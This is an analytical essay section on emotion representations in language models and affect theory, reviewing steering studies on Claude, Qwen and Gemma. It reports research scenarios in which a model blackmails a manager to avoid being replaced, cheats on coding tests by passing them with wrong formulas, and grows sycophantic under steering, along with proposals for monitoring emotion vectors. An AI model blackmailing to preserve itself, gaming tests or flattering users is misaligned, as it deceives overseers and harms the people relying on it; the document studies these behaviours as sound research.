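Critics often say that free energy applies to too many systems to explain affect. On Friston's account, as Solms presents it, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings in the right way, including a bacterium or a plant, can be described as minimising free energy. Solms replies that feeling requires much more, including several needs, a way to rank them, and situations that reflexes can't handle. This excludes bacteria, but it means that these extra conditions, rather than free energy, explain most of feeling.

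Preferences create a related problem because a theorist can choose them to fit almost any behaviour. If a robot runs its battery flat, the theorist can say afterwards that it preferred a flat battery. A model with preferences fixed in advance is easier to prove wrong. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* used such a model, and its prediction about difficult layouts failed. The failure counts in favour of this kind of research because it shows that such models can be proved wrong, but it doesn't test the general principle.

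The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects on the basis of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the nature of living things, so performing the right computations is not enough. Solms and colleagues reply that the principles Seth uses to explain affect, such as active inference and the free energy principle, don't depend on any particular material. They also quote him as allowing that physical robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis", and report that he accepts such robots could be artificially alive and conscious.

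That concession concerns robots with physical bodies that need energy and can break, so it doesn't cover their own agent, whose body is simulated. They say a wrong inference about its needs moves the agent towards "its own oblivion", but in the group's published foraging experiments, death only ended a trial, and the agent began the next one with everything it had learned.

Seth's objection is therefore a serious challenge to the claim that the agent feels its uncertainty. It doesn't affect the claim about the agent's choices, because a simulated shortage of oxygen can change what a program does next even if the program isn't alive.

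## Emotion representations in language models and their effect on choices

The foraging agents' designers gave them needs, but nobody programs emotions into a language model. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of human writing, and its developer then trains it to answer as an assistant. A model that represents people's emotions will predict their words better, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one.

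In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activation for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. Strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed which activities the model said it preferred, and how often it resorted to blackmail or cheated on programming tasks.

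### Probing and steering

The researchers had the model write roughly 205,000 short stories, 1,200 for each emotion word. The stories covered 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought.

They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion e, they averaged the activations over its stories to get mₑ, and subtracted m, the average over all the emotions:

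vₑ = mₑ − m.

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed the main ways activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, because these had sometimes affected the results. The emotion vector is what remains. Most experiments used vectors from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

To probe the model, a researcher measures how far its current activation, h, points along the vector. If v has length 1, the reading is h·v. To steer the model, she adds some of the vector to the activation:

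h′ = h + sNv,

where N is the typical length of an activation at that layer and s is the steering strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If h = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0. With N = 5 and s = 0.1, steering changes the activation to (4.3, 2.4) and raises the reading to 4.5. A negative s lowers it.

### What the vectors respond to

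Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors captured emotion or something else, such as the plots of the stories. When they ran the vectors over a large collection of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The matching vectors also responded to twelve messages the researchers wrote to suggest an emotion without naming it, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning. When they asked the steered model what had just happened, it didn't describe events from the stories.

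In the most convincing test, a user says how much Tylenol, a common painkiller, they have taken, and only the dose changes. As it rises from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. The wording is otherwise almost the same, so the vectors can't just be responding to vocabulary. In one version the user says they feel great, but a dose of 8,000 mg still activates the "terrified" vector. This activation reflects the model's evaluation of the danger and isn't simply a copy of the user's mood, although the danger is to the user, not the model.

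The two main axes along which the vectors differ also resemble valence and arousal. The first accounts for 26% of the variation among the vectors and the second for 15%. Across the 45 words that could be compared with human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated at 0.81 with valence, and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal. This did not surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who expect that a simple program for representing word meanings would produce a similar arrangement. The arrangement is good evidence that the vectors carry emotional meaning, but a system can represent emotional meaning without having anything that functions like an emotion.

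### Preferences between activities

The first test of whether the vectors affect choice used 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping plan a terrorist attack. The researchers asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against one another. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

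The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' activation as it read the description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. The match was far from perfect. For example, work that the model finds "genuinely boring" activated the "blissful" vector about as much as working closely with a human partner did, but ranked far lower.

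The intervention steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the more strongly a vector correlated with the model's original preferences, the more adding it changed those preferences (r = 0.85).

An average rise would put formatting tables level with translating text, and an average fall would put it level with an unflattering comparison to another AI system. Fraud against the elderly would stay near the bottom even with 212 extra points. The vectors therefore bias the model's preferences but don't overturn them.

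However, the steering may have been strong enough to make the model lose track of what the activity was, which could explain some of the change in preferences. The steering strength was 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. In a separate check, the researchers steered the model with the "blissful" vector while asking it to describe defrauding elderly people. At a strength of 0.3, the model called fraud delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. The choices were also hypothetical, and the model didn't have to do any of the activities.

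### Blackmail

The later experiments used much weaker steering and gave the model a task. In the blackmail test, it plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the manager with authority over the change, is having an affair. The model can reason in a private scratchpad before sending any emails. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version is too likely to recognise the scenario as a test and never blackmails anyone in it.

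The researchers first ran six variations of the scenario fifty times each. The variations that led to more blackmail tended to have more activity in the "desperate" vector and less in the "calm" vector, even before the model began its answer. The researchers then steered the model with these vectors. The table gives the results at a steering strength of 0.05 for one version of the scenario and for a programming task in which the model could cheat.

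| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Two other accounts misreport these figures slightly. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), attributes the rise from 22% to 72% to adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm", but those were separate runs, and the 72% came from "desperate" alone. Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives 22% as the rate across a set of scenarios, whereas the paper gives it for a single scenario.

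Valence alone doesn't explain the results, just as it doesn't explain how fear and anger affect people's judgements. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. Subtracting "nervous" made it more common, and the model then expressed few of the moral doubts it usually expresses even when it chooses blackmail. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage over Kyle. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result, so a lower rate of blackmail can mean worse behaviour.

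The fall to 0% is harder to interpret than the rise because Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of the "desperate" vector, rather than whatever amount was already there. If the natural reading was 0.2 and they subtracted 0.5, the model ended up at −0.3 instead of zero. The result shows that steering against the vector prevents blackmail, but it doesn't quite show that the model's ordinary level of "desperate" activity caused the 22% rate.

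### Cheating and flattery

A program is reward hacking when it earns a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the task from the table, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit. Python's built-in function took five times that long. The test lists all happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so a short formula could pass the tests while giving wrong totals for other lists.

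In one run without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, was very active as the model considered the shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed. Across seven impossible tasks of this kind, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. It cheated about 65% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "calm" vector and about 10% of the time when they strongly added it.

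When the researchers subtracted the "calm" representation, the model's output contained bursts of capital letters and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added the "desperate" representation, the model sometimes cheated while writing methodical prose with no sign of emotion. In those runs, emotional words in the model's own output can't have caused the bias.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector generally made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. In one example, a user says that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely explains coincidence and suggests a dated, sealed test. With more "loving", it praises the user's extraordinary intuition. With much less "calm", it swears and tells the user to see a psychiatrist immediately. A bias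 that helps in one situation can therefore be harmful in another, since the "calm" vector that prevented blackmail and most of the cheating also made the model more willing to go along with a delusion.

These results are the best evidence so far that something like an emotion can bias what a language model does. The effects are large and reverse when the steering is reversed, and related vectors differ in sensible ways. But desperate people in stories also lie and cheat, so the desperation vector may work by making the model continue the story of a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it makes little practical difference, because the model does all its work by playing a character, the Assistant.

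### The emotion of the current passage

The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write. They don't persist like the sadness of a person who gets terrible news in the morning and would probably still be sad while reading a cheerful email that afternoon. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, the "desperate" vector is active while the model reads Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It becomes active again when the model considers Alex's own position with seven minutes left, and subsides when the model goes back to ordinary emails.

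The vectors carry some context forward. In one test, a user says their marriage has been either hard or good lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stays slightly more active in the good version throughout the shared description, and the gap is pronounced just before the model replies. In another test, a sentence says one person is calm and another is upset. When the text mentions one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again.

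The researchers also looked for a signal that would stay on for as long as a character had an emotion, whether or not the emotion was relevant. They trained a probe to pick one of 15 emotions from invented dialogues in which characters showed their emotions, hid them, or talked about something else. It was right 39% of the time when a character discussed a neutral topic and 71% to 83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

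Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the Assistant, though they allow that their methods could have missed one. They suggest that the model may not need one because it is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Transformers store the results of processing earlier tokens and look them up when needed, so the model could work out again at each step that the Assistant is in a desperate position, without staying desperate between steps. They conclude that a lasting state may be the wrong thing to require of such a system.

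This seems partly right. If the model recovers the same emotion every time it makes a decision, its choices could be biased for as long as a person's would be. But a bad mood also affects things unrelated to its cause, as when someone worried about money snaps at a colleague about a meeting. A state that the model looks up only when it is relevant would not have this effect. One could test this by putting a distressing event early in a long session, giving the model an unrelated task, and seeing whether the event changes its choices. Until someone does, the vectors don't clearly meet the condition that an emotion outlasts its trigger.

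### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses one set of directions to represent the present speaker's emotions and an almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. Adding the vector for "the other speaker is afraid" made the model offer reassurance, and adding the one for "the other speaker is angry" made it apologise. Adding the vector for "the present speaker is afraid" made it beg for help.

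However, the present speaker can be anyone, because the researchers found nearly the same directions when they relabelled the human and the Assistant as Person 1 and Person 2. The model also had broadly similar patterns of emotion before its assistant training. That training mostly changed how active the vectors were, making "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The model seems to have acquired the vectors by learning to write about people in general, and then used them for the Assistant as well.

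Sofroniew and colleagues consider this sharing of vectors between characters a real difference from human emotion. They acknowledge that they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant, partly because they derived the vectors from stories about other characters.

### Does an emotion vector reorganise anything?

Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion must interpret a situation in context and reorganise how the system processes everything else. They don't think a language model needs a face, a racing heart or feelings to have an emotion. They say even a crowd can be afraid, if its members' attention narrows to a threat and they decide faster together.

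They give the Anthropic study partial credit for the first, since the vectors respond to what a situation means. But they object that the study treats a consistent pattern for each emotion as evidence of a distinct emotion, while brain imaging finds that the same emotion produces different patterns of activity in different people and situations. They conclude that the vectors are probably learned concepts of emotions.

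The conclusion is plausible, and close to what Sofroniew and colleagues say themselves, but variability is a weak argument for it. An emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it would be a single vector even if each story produced a somewhat different pattern. A functional analogue of fear also doesn't have to be distributed the way fear is in a human brain, as Goldenberg and Gross's own example of the crowd suggests.

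When a person becomes afraid, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to act, for as long as the episode lasts. Goldenberg and Gross's second and more important point is that nothing like this happens in Claude, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. They argue that an emotion vector changes the output just as any other feature of the context would.

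The structure is indeed fixed, in that every token goes through the same layers in the same order. But this doesn't fix where the model's attention goes. When a transformer processes a token, it computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into shares of attention:

share of token j = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ).

The scores depend on the current activation, so anything that changes the activation can change the shares of attention. Suppose two earlier emails, one containing a threat and the other the company's rules, both have a score of 1, so each gets half of the attention. If adding the "afraid" vector raised the threat's score to 2, its share would rise to 73%. The model's weights would stay the same, much as a person's brain in a moment of fear uses its existing connections to attend to different things.

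This calculation shows only that attention could narrow. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that some parts of the network may attend to the preferred activity because of its valence, but they didn't establish this. So Goldenberg and Gross are right that the study doesn't demonstrate narrowing, but they go too far in saying that there is none. An experimenter could settle the question by adding the "afraid" vector while the model reads a fixed text, measuring how much attention goes to the threatening parts, and repeating this with an equally long vector for something unemotional. The comparison would also test Goldenberg and Gross's claim that emotion vectors work like any other feature.

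The critique is right about speed for a single token, since fear can't make the model skip a layer. But an assistant can take more or fewer tokens to reach a decision, which is a better match for how long a person deliberates. On motivation, "angry" led the model to expose a secret while "desperate" led it to bargain with the same secret, which is hard to describe without mentioning something like a change in goals. The critique is strongest on duration, because the researchers found no state that the model itself sustains.

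### Planning under steering

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on these points from a different model, Qwen3-8B. Its weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the work, which they can't easily do with Claude. Sun and colleagues described emotion by valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10.

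To find signals inside a language model that match emotions, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model the same task with different emotional labels and picked out the features that consistently changed. They then steered the model with these features.

The steering affected the model's reasoning as well as its tone. On tests of logic, programming and mathematics, the model produced a usable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often when steered toward positive valence than toward negative. According to Sun and colleagues, very high arousal tended to make it stop reasoning too early, which is roughly the kind of change in decision speed that Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

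Sun and colleagues also built an agent with three parts. A planner drew up the steps, a decider judged the plans and chose the final answer, and an executor carried the steps out.

| What they measured | Setting | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the agent could carry out | Valence −3 | 33.2% more |
| How often it revised its plan | Arousal +3 | 46.0% less |
| Tasks completed successfully | Valence −3 | 16.0% more |
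| Tasks completed successfully | Arousal +3 | 16.7% more |
| Tasks completed successfully | Dominance +3 | 28.0% more |

The executor changed least, probably because it mostly used tools. Mildly negative valence improved the agent's planning and, in a separate test, cut the rate of harmful, biased or false outputs by 52.7%. In Claude, however, adding "desperate" made behaviour much worse. Since negative states had such different effects, it would be a mistake to conclude that positive states are safe and negative ones dangerous.

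Performance usually peaked at moderate settings and fell at the extremes. Sun and colleagues compare this with the finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. A strong push in any direction can also damage a network's reasoning, which would produce the same curve. But general damage alone is unlikely to explain the drop at the extremes, because performance on the logic test varied by 34.1% across the valence settings with the chosen features and by only 3.4% with randomly chosen ones.

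Sun and colleagues report the best of several settings for each measure, which tends to exaggerate effects. They found the features by attaching emotional labels to tasks, so the features may represent an instruction to act like a cheerful or gloomy person. They also kept each setting the same throughout a task. Their results suggest that a steady emotional signal would alter planning, revising and choosing together, but they don't show that the model produces such a signal on its own.

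### Tracing the circuits

Steering changes a whole layer at once, so it can't show which parts of the network produce an emotion vector. Wang and colleagues looked for these parts in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025). They focused on attention heads, units that each calculate their own attention shares. They took a reading along an emotion vector, set one head's output to zero, and took another reading. The heads whose removal lowered the reading most contributed most to the emotion. They then switched these heads off or strengthened them to control the emotion in the model's writing.

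*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to models that process images as well as text. When the researchers blocked the heads they had identified for anger, the model's output matched the intended emotion much less well. They also found that units in an earlier stage responded to causes, such as killing, while units in a later stage responded to the emotion itself, such as anger. This order is reminiscent of appraisal theories.

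Both studies tested removal as well as addition, but they measured only whether the output expressed an emotion, not whether the same heads influence a choice. The obvious next experiment is to switch off the heads that produce "desperate" and see whether the model still cheats.

### Emotion vectors as a warning sign

Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors during training and use, so that a surge in "desperate" or "panicked" would prompt a closer look at the model's behavior. The methodical cheating is a good reason to do this, because someone reading only the model's words would have had no warning. The researchers have run the vectors over more than 6,000 transcripts from tests and over a sample from training. The "frustrated" vector was active when a program's windows didn't respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector was active when the model had to promote a user who turned out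 not to exist. In one long programming session, "desperate" became active as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget.

Anthropic warns against simply training models to sound composed, since they might learn to hide their emotion representations while still acting on them. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't express. The vector for unexpressed anger was active while the model wrote its politely worded blackmail email. These vectors don't seem to represent a hidden emotion, because adding them made characters deny being upset but had little effect on the rate of blackmail.

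False alarms would also be a problem. When a user wrote that they planned to kill themselves that night, the "desperate" vector was extremely active on both the message and the model's urgent advice to call a crisis line. A monitor that interrupted the model at that point would have blocked appropriate advice.

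## Whether language models' internal signals work as markers or as quantities

An emotion vector can change a model's choice while a researcher adds it to the model's activations. A somatic marker also requires the agent to link an earlier event with a good or bad state, and that state must come back when the agent considers a similar option. Researchers have started to test language models for markers, partly with the card game that Damasio's group gave to its patients. Some useful measurements exist for quantities of affect like those Freud described, but the most informative experiments have only been proposed.

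### Winning the card game without markers

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the Iowa Gambling Task to 120 people and five language models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each player drew 80 cards. The models' training data might have included descriptions of the original game, so the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs.

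All five models chose the good decks more reliably than the people did. All except GPT-4o also scored close to two simple strategies that do very well in games like this. One of these strategies, which involves no gut feelings, usually picks the deck with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random.

The models played differently from people, though. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred deck D, which rarely loses, while o4-mini and DeepSeek preferred deck C, which loses more often but in smaller amounts. The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices and estimated that the language models relied more than people on the accumulated results, reacted more strongly to wins and losses, and chose the deck with the highest estimated value more consistently.

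All the models except GPT-4o also gave extra weight to losses. This weight is a number set to make the formula fit their choices, so it doesn't by itself show emotion. A program that doubled every loss before taking an average would show the same pattern.

More importantly, the prompt listed the models' earlier choices and results before each new choice. Damasio thought people needed markers in this game because they couldn't keep track of each deck's net result, and a written list removes that difficulty. How well a model plays therefore doesn't show whether it uses markers, since it could play well by using the list or play poorly because it habitually picks whichever option comes first.

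A better test would imitate the brain damage in Damasio's patients. An experimenter would look for a signal that separates good decks from bad ones while the model considers them, remove it, and ask the model what each deck pays on average. If the answers stayed accurate but the choices got worse, the model would resemble those patients. Li and colleagues studied only choices, so their results can't settle this.

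### Storing an emotion and bringing it back

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to give a model something like a somatic marker by intervening on its activations. The model, Gemma 3 1B, has about a billion weights and can run on a home computer.

Glover split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Sun and colleagues did. Of the 16,384 features at a late layer, 310 were active in emotional passages and nearly inactive in neutral ones. To store an event, a program runs a description of it through the model, selects the 50 features that differ most from the average over all stored events, and combines them into a vector that Glover calls an echo. The program also records which features are unusually active at an early layer, as a description of the setting. When a later text has a similar setting, the program steers the model by adding the echo to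 the late-layer activations at every token the model writes.

Glover compared four conditions, in which the model had no memory of the event, only a written label describing what had happened, only the echo, or both the label and the echo. Glover meant the label-only condition to resemble the state of Damasio's patients.

One experiment tested how the model described places. The program stored three frightening events in an abandoned warehouse district (a robbery, a dog bite and a fall through a rotten floor) and three pleasant ones in a sunny marketplace. The model then continued stories set in seven other scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from another company that was not told the condition, rated how threatening each continuation was on a scale from 1 to 10. At a strength of 0.05, the echo alone raised the average rating for a dark residential street from 3.45 to 4.88 and lowered the rating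 for a return to the marketplace from 2.45 to 1.80, so it evidently didn't just make everything frightening. The written label had a larger effect in both places, with ratings of 6.60 and 1.15.

In the other experiment, the model had to choose between two paths. Earlier travellers on the blue path had suffered injuries, broken equipment and delays, while those on the red path had arrived safely. Without any memory, the model usually chose blue, partly because of a bias toward the word "blue" and partly because of a bias toward the first option. Glover tried echo strengths from 0.01 to 0.30 and found no effect below 0.15, including at 0.05, then a jump from 15% to 67% good choices at 0.20. The main comparison used 0.20, with 40 valid trials in each condition, and each path came first in half of them.

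| Condition | Good choices, blue path first | Good choices, red path first | Good choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Label only | 10% | About 95% | 52% |
| Echo only | Not reported | Not reported | 22% |
| Label and echo | 70% | 90% | 80% |

Glover reports the overall figures and those for trials with the blue path first. Each order had 20 trials, so the figures for trials with the red path first follow from these. The model with only a label nearly always chose well when the good path, red, came first and badly when it came second. Its average of 52% therefore reflects a strong habit of choosing the first path rather than indecision. The echo improved choices only when the blue path came first, where the model had to go against this habit to act on its information.

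This is roughly where a marker should help. But a strong push might also help here by weakening the habit and leaving the label to decide. The result for the echo alone counts against this explanation, because a weaker habit should have moved the choices towards 50%, and they stayed at 22%. However, the experiment didn't test an equally strong, unemotional vector, like the random features that Sun and colleagues used as a control. Such a test seems especially necessary because, at a strength of 0.20, about half of the model's responses drifted into unrelated stories. Glover also chose this strength because it worked on the same task, and choosing it that way tends to exaggerate an effect.

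### What the echo marks

In Damasio's account, the brain learns to link a kind of situation with a bodily state. In Glover's system, the program makes the link, and Gemma's weights never change. Glover also designed the rule for judging whether two settings are similar, after a standard measure scored every pair as almost identical.

One could reasonably count the model and the program together as the agent, just as a robot includes its memory, and nobody had to specify which new places resembled the warehouse district. But the agent didn't learn from the results of its own choices. Glover wrote the events, and the model read about them. A player in the Iowa game learns that a deck is bad by drawing from it and losing money.

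A marker is also attached to a particular option. Glover's program adds the same echo at every token, whether the model is writing about the blue path or the red one, so only the label indicates which path to avoid. This would explain why the echo had no effect by itself, and it makes the echo more like a general alarm than a marker.

An experimenter could test this by adding the echo only where the text describes the blue path, much as Sofroniew and colleagues steered their model on only half of the activities it compared. If the echo then turned the model away from the blue path without any label, it would be working as a marker for that option.

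Glover describes the result as a replication of Damasio's core finding. It fits the view Bechara and his colleagues later defended, that emotion helps people act on what they already know. But the echo without the label left the choices almost unchanged, so the result doesn't fit the more famous claim that hidden markers steer people before they know anything about the decks.

The larger gap is that the echo represents the emotional content of a story, not a condition of the system. It comes from text about someone who was robbed and bitten, and nothing in Gemma got better or worse when it read that text. The echo therefore fails the test, which a map of an agent's own battery or memory could pass.

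Glover imagines a more suitable case, in which a coding agent once caused a service to fail and the echo of that event makes the agent more careful before the next release. The event would belong to the agent's own history, but the echo would still have to represent something about the agent's condition, such as its chance of completing its work, and not just the emotion people usually attach to a failed release.

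The echo also depended on the program to sustain it. When Glover let it weaken over the first 5 to 20 tokens, performance got worse. Safe experiences often make human fears fade, but the experiments did not show that they do the same to an echo. Without such fading, a single disaster could leave an agent avoiding every release, however safe, which Glover compares to a phobia.

### Anger before the game

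Emotions unrelated to the options can also make people choose badly. Someone furious about a parking fine may choose the wrong phone contract. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, looked for this effect in four models playing the Iowa game: GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Each model first wrote about 100 words describing an imagined scene that would make it feel a strong emotion, such as anger, without naming the emotion. In one scene, a friend unfairly loses a job while the whole team watches in silence. Before the game, the researchers inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. This comes close to testing whether a distressing event affects a later, unrelated task.

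The researchers checked that the scenes conveyed the intended emotions. Three people sorted 80 of them into anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness, and were right 95% of the time on average. Language models also rated the scenes for valence and arousal, but they were told to rate the emotion in the text, not their own. These checks show that the scenes were emotional, but not that writing one put the model into a lasting state. The researchers didn't measure activations during the game.

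Each model played as three kinds of agent. One received a list of past results, one wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and one kept a short written memory of lessons from the game. Each of the twelve combinations of model and agent played 18 times in a neutral condition and 18 times after the angry scene. The angry scene did not significantly change the balance of good and bad choices over the first 40 rounds for any combination.

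However, the study had only 18 games per condition, so it could reliably detect only large effects, of around 0.7 standard deviations. Llama did worse when angry in all three versions, a drop equivalent to about two in 40 choices changing from good to bad. None of these differences was significant alone, but because they all went in the same direction, it is too early to say that anger has no effect on this model.

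Anger had clearer effects on how some agents explored the decks. The researchers report each effect as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the agent with a list of results, the table shows how anger changed the number of different decks it tried in its first ten rounds.

| Model | Effect of anger on the number of decks tried (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.87 |
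| Qwen3-4B | −0.85 |
| GPT-oss-20b | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.56 |

The angry Qwen2.5-7B agent also settled on one deck about 11 rounds sooner (d = −1.29), while the angry GPT-oss-20b agent settled later (d = +0.85). In another version of the game, where GPT-oss-20b kept a written memory, angry agents that began badly recovered less in the next 20 rounds. Ho and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity to penalties.

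The researchers made many comparisons, so chance probably produced some of these results, but it probably doesn't explain the 11-round difference (p = 0.0003). It is harder to accept that one emotion was at work in all the models, since their behavior shifted in opposite directions. It seems more likely that each model has its own way of continuing a conversation that began with an angry story. The story also stayed in the context throughout the game, so any effect could come from rereading it.

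The study provides little evidence for or against somatic markers, because the anger came from outside the game and was not connected to any particular deck. A marker would have to come from the agent's wins and losses.

### Measuring an amount of affect

Freud's account requires a quantity that can vary separately from its content, lasts until something discharges it, can move to another idea, and affects choice in proportion to its size. In a language model, the obvious candidate is the projection of the model's activations onto an emotion vector, but the way these networks handle magnitudes complicates every measurement of it.

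Before most parts of the network use an activation, the model rescales it to a roughly standard length, a step called normalisation. The activation (4, 2) from the earlier steering example has a reading of 4.0 along the vector (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the activation to (8, 4) doubles the reading to 8.0. But if the model rescales both activations to a length of 1, the next part of the network receives (0.89, 0.45) in both cases, with a reading of 0.89. A larger raw reading may therefore have no effect, so an experimenter should measure what share of the activation points along the emotion vector.

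One could test whether the amount is separate from the content by varying how serious a situation is while keeping the subject of the passage fixed. If they are separate, the activation's component along the "afraid" direction should change while a probe for the subject stays steady. The painkiller test by Sofroniew and colleagues came close to this, but changing the dose also changes the content. Their steering results suggest that the separation has a limit, since strong enough steering made the model's description drift from the activity it was describing.

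The evidence on persistence is better. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) describes an experiment in which versions of Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B wrote replies of up to 512 tokens to emotional messages. The experiment tested whether a probe could identify the user's emotion from the activations at points up to 400 tokens into the reply. The probe's accuracy fell further into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable the longest, while positive emotions faded soon after a brief acknowledgement.

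A signal that fades without any action is more like arousal than like Freud's quantity. But the probe measured how well one can identify the user's emotion, which isn't the same as the strength of an emotion in the model.

Stored context makes it harder to interpret an emotion's persistence. The emotion could reappear because the model looks up the original event again, or because the tokens in between have carried it forward. To tell which, an experimenter could have the model read about a distressing event and then a long neutral passage, and block any later attention to the event. The emotion reading at the next decision would collapse if the model had been looking the event up, and survive if the passage had carried the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the model looks emotions up, but they didn't run this test.

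None of these studies tested for transfer, which would be the most distinctive finding. Suppose a coding agent has failed five times to repair a payment program but has had no trouble with a login program. The experimenter then tells it to switch to the login program. If affect moves as Freud supposed, the "frustrated" reading should fall at later mentions of payments and rise by a similar amount at mentions of the login. If only the login reading rises, the frustration has spread by association.

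Normalisation could make affect appear to transfer when it hasn't. When an activation has a fixed length, a larger share for one direction leaves less for the others. For example, if two perpendicular directions make up the whole activation, their squared shares must add up to 1, as in 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If one share rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the other must fall from 0.8 to 0.6, even though no affect has moved. The experimenter can avoid this by taking the payment and login readings at different tokens, since the model rescales each token's activation separately.

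The existing evidence points slightly against transfer. When the texts about one calm and one upset person returned to one of them, the model's signal for the other person's emotion stayed low. However, nothing in those texts would have led the model to suppress either emotion.

The steering experiments on Claude provide good evidence of graded effects, within limits. Cheating rose as the researchers added more of the "desperate" vector, but blackmail peaked at a strength of only 0.025 for the "angry" vector and then declined. The change was more abrupt in Glover's experiment, where good choices rose from 15% to 67% at a strength of 0.20, but Glover found no effect at 0.10. If equal increases in strength had multiplied the odds of a good choice by the same factor, the rate at 0.10 would have been about 37%. Freud's theory allows for such a threshold, because it holds that a path stays closed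 until enough quantity reaches it. It is hard to see what pattern the theory would rule out, other than no effect at all.

All these strengths were also artificial. A fairer test would run one scenario many times without steering, record the signal just before each decision, and then set it to the high and low values seen in those runs. If the choices still differed, ordinary amounts of the signal would affect decisions, not just unusually strong steering.

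### Whether expression discharges anything

Sofroniew and colleagues observed emotion readings fall after an action. In one transcript, a user wants to get young, low-income players of a game with gambling features to spend more. The "angry" vector is active while the model lists the possible harms, weaker when it refuses, and much weaker when it offers to help with something else. The researchers suggest that the refusal may have resolved an emotional tension.

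The simpler explanation is that the vector follows the emotion of the current passage, and an offer of help is friendlier than a list of harms. The programming run in which the model cheated is also hard to explain as discharge. After the tests passed, the "desperate" reading partly returned while the model checked its solution. If success had used up the affect, it shouldn't have come back without a new failure, though checking the solution could have raised a new worry.

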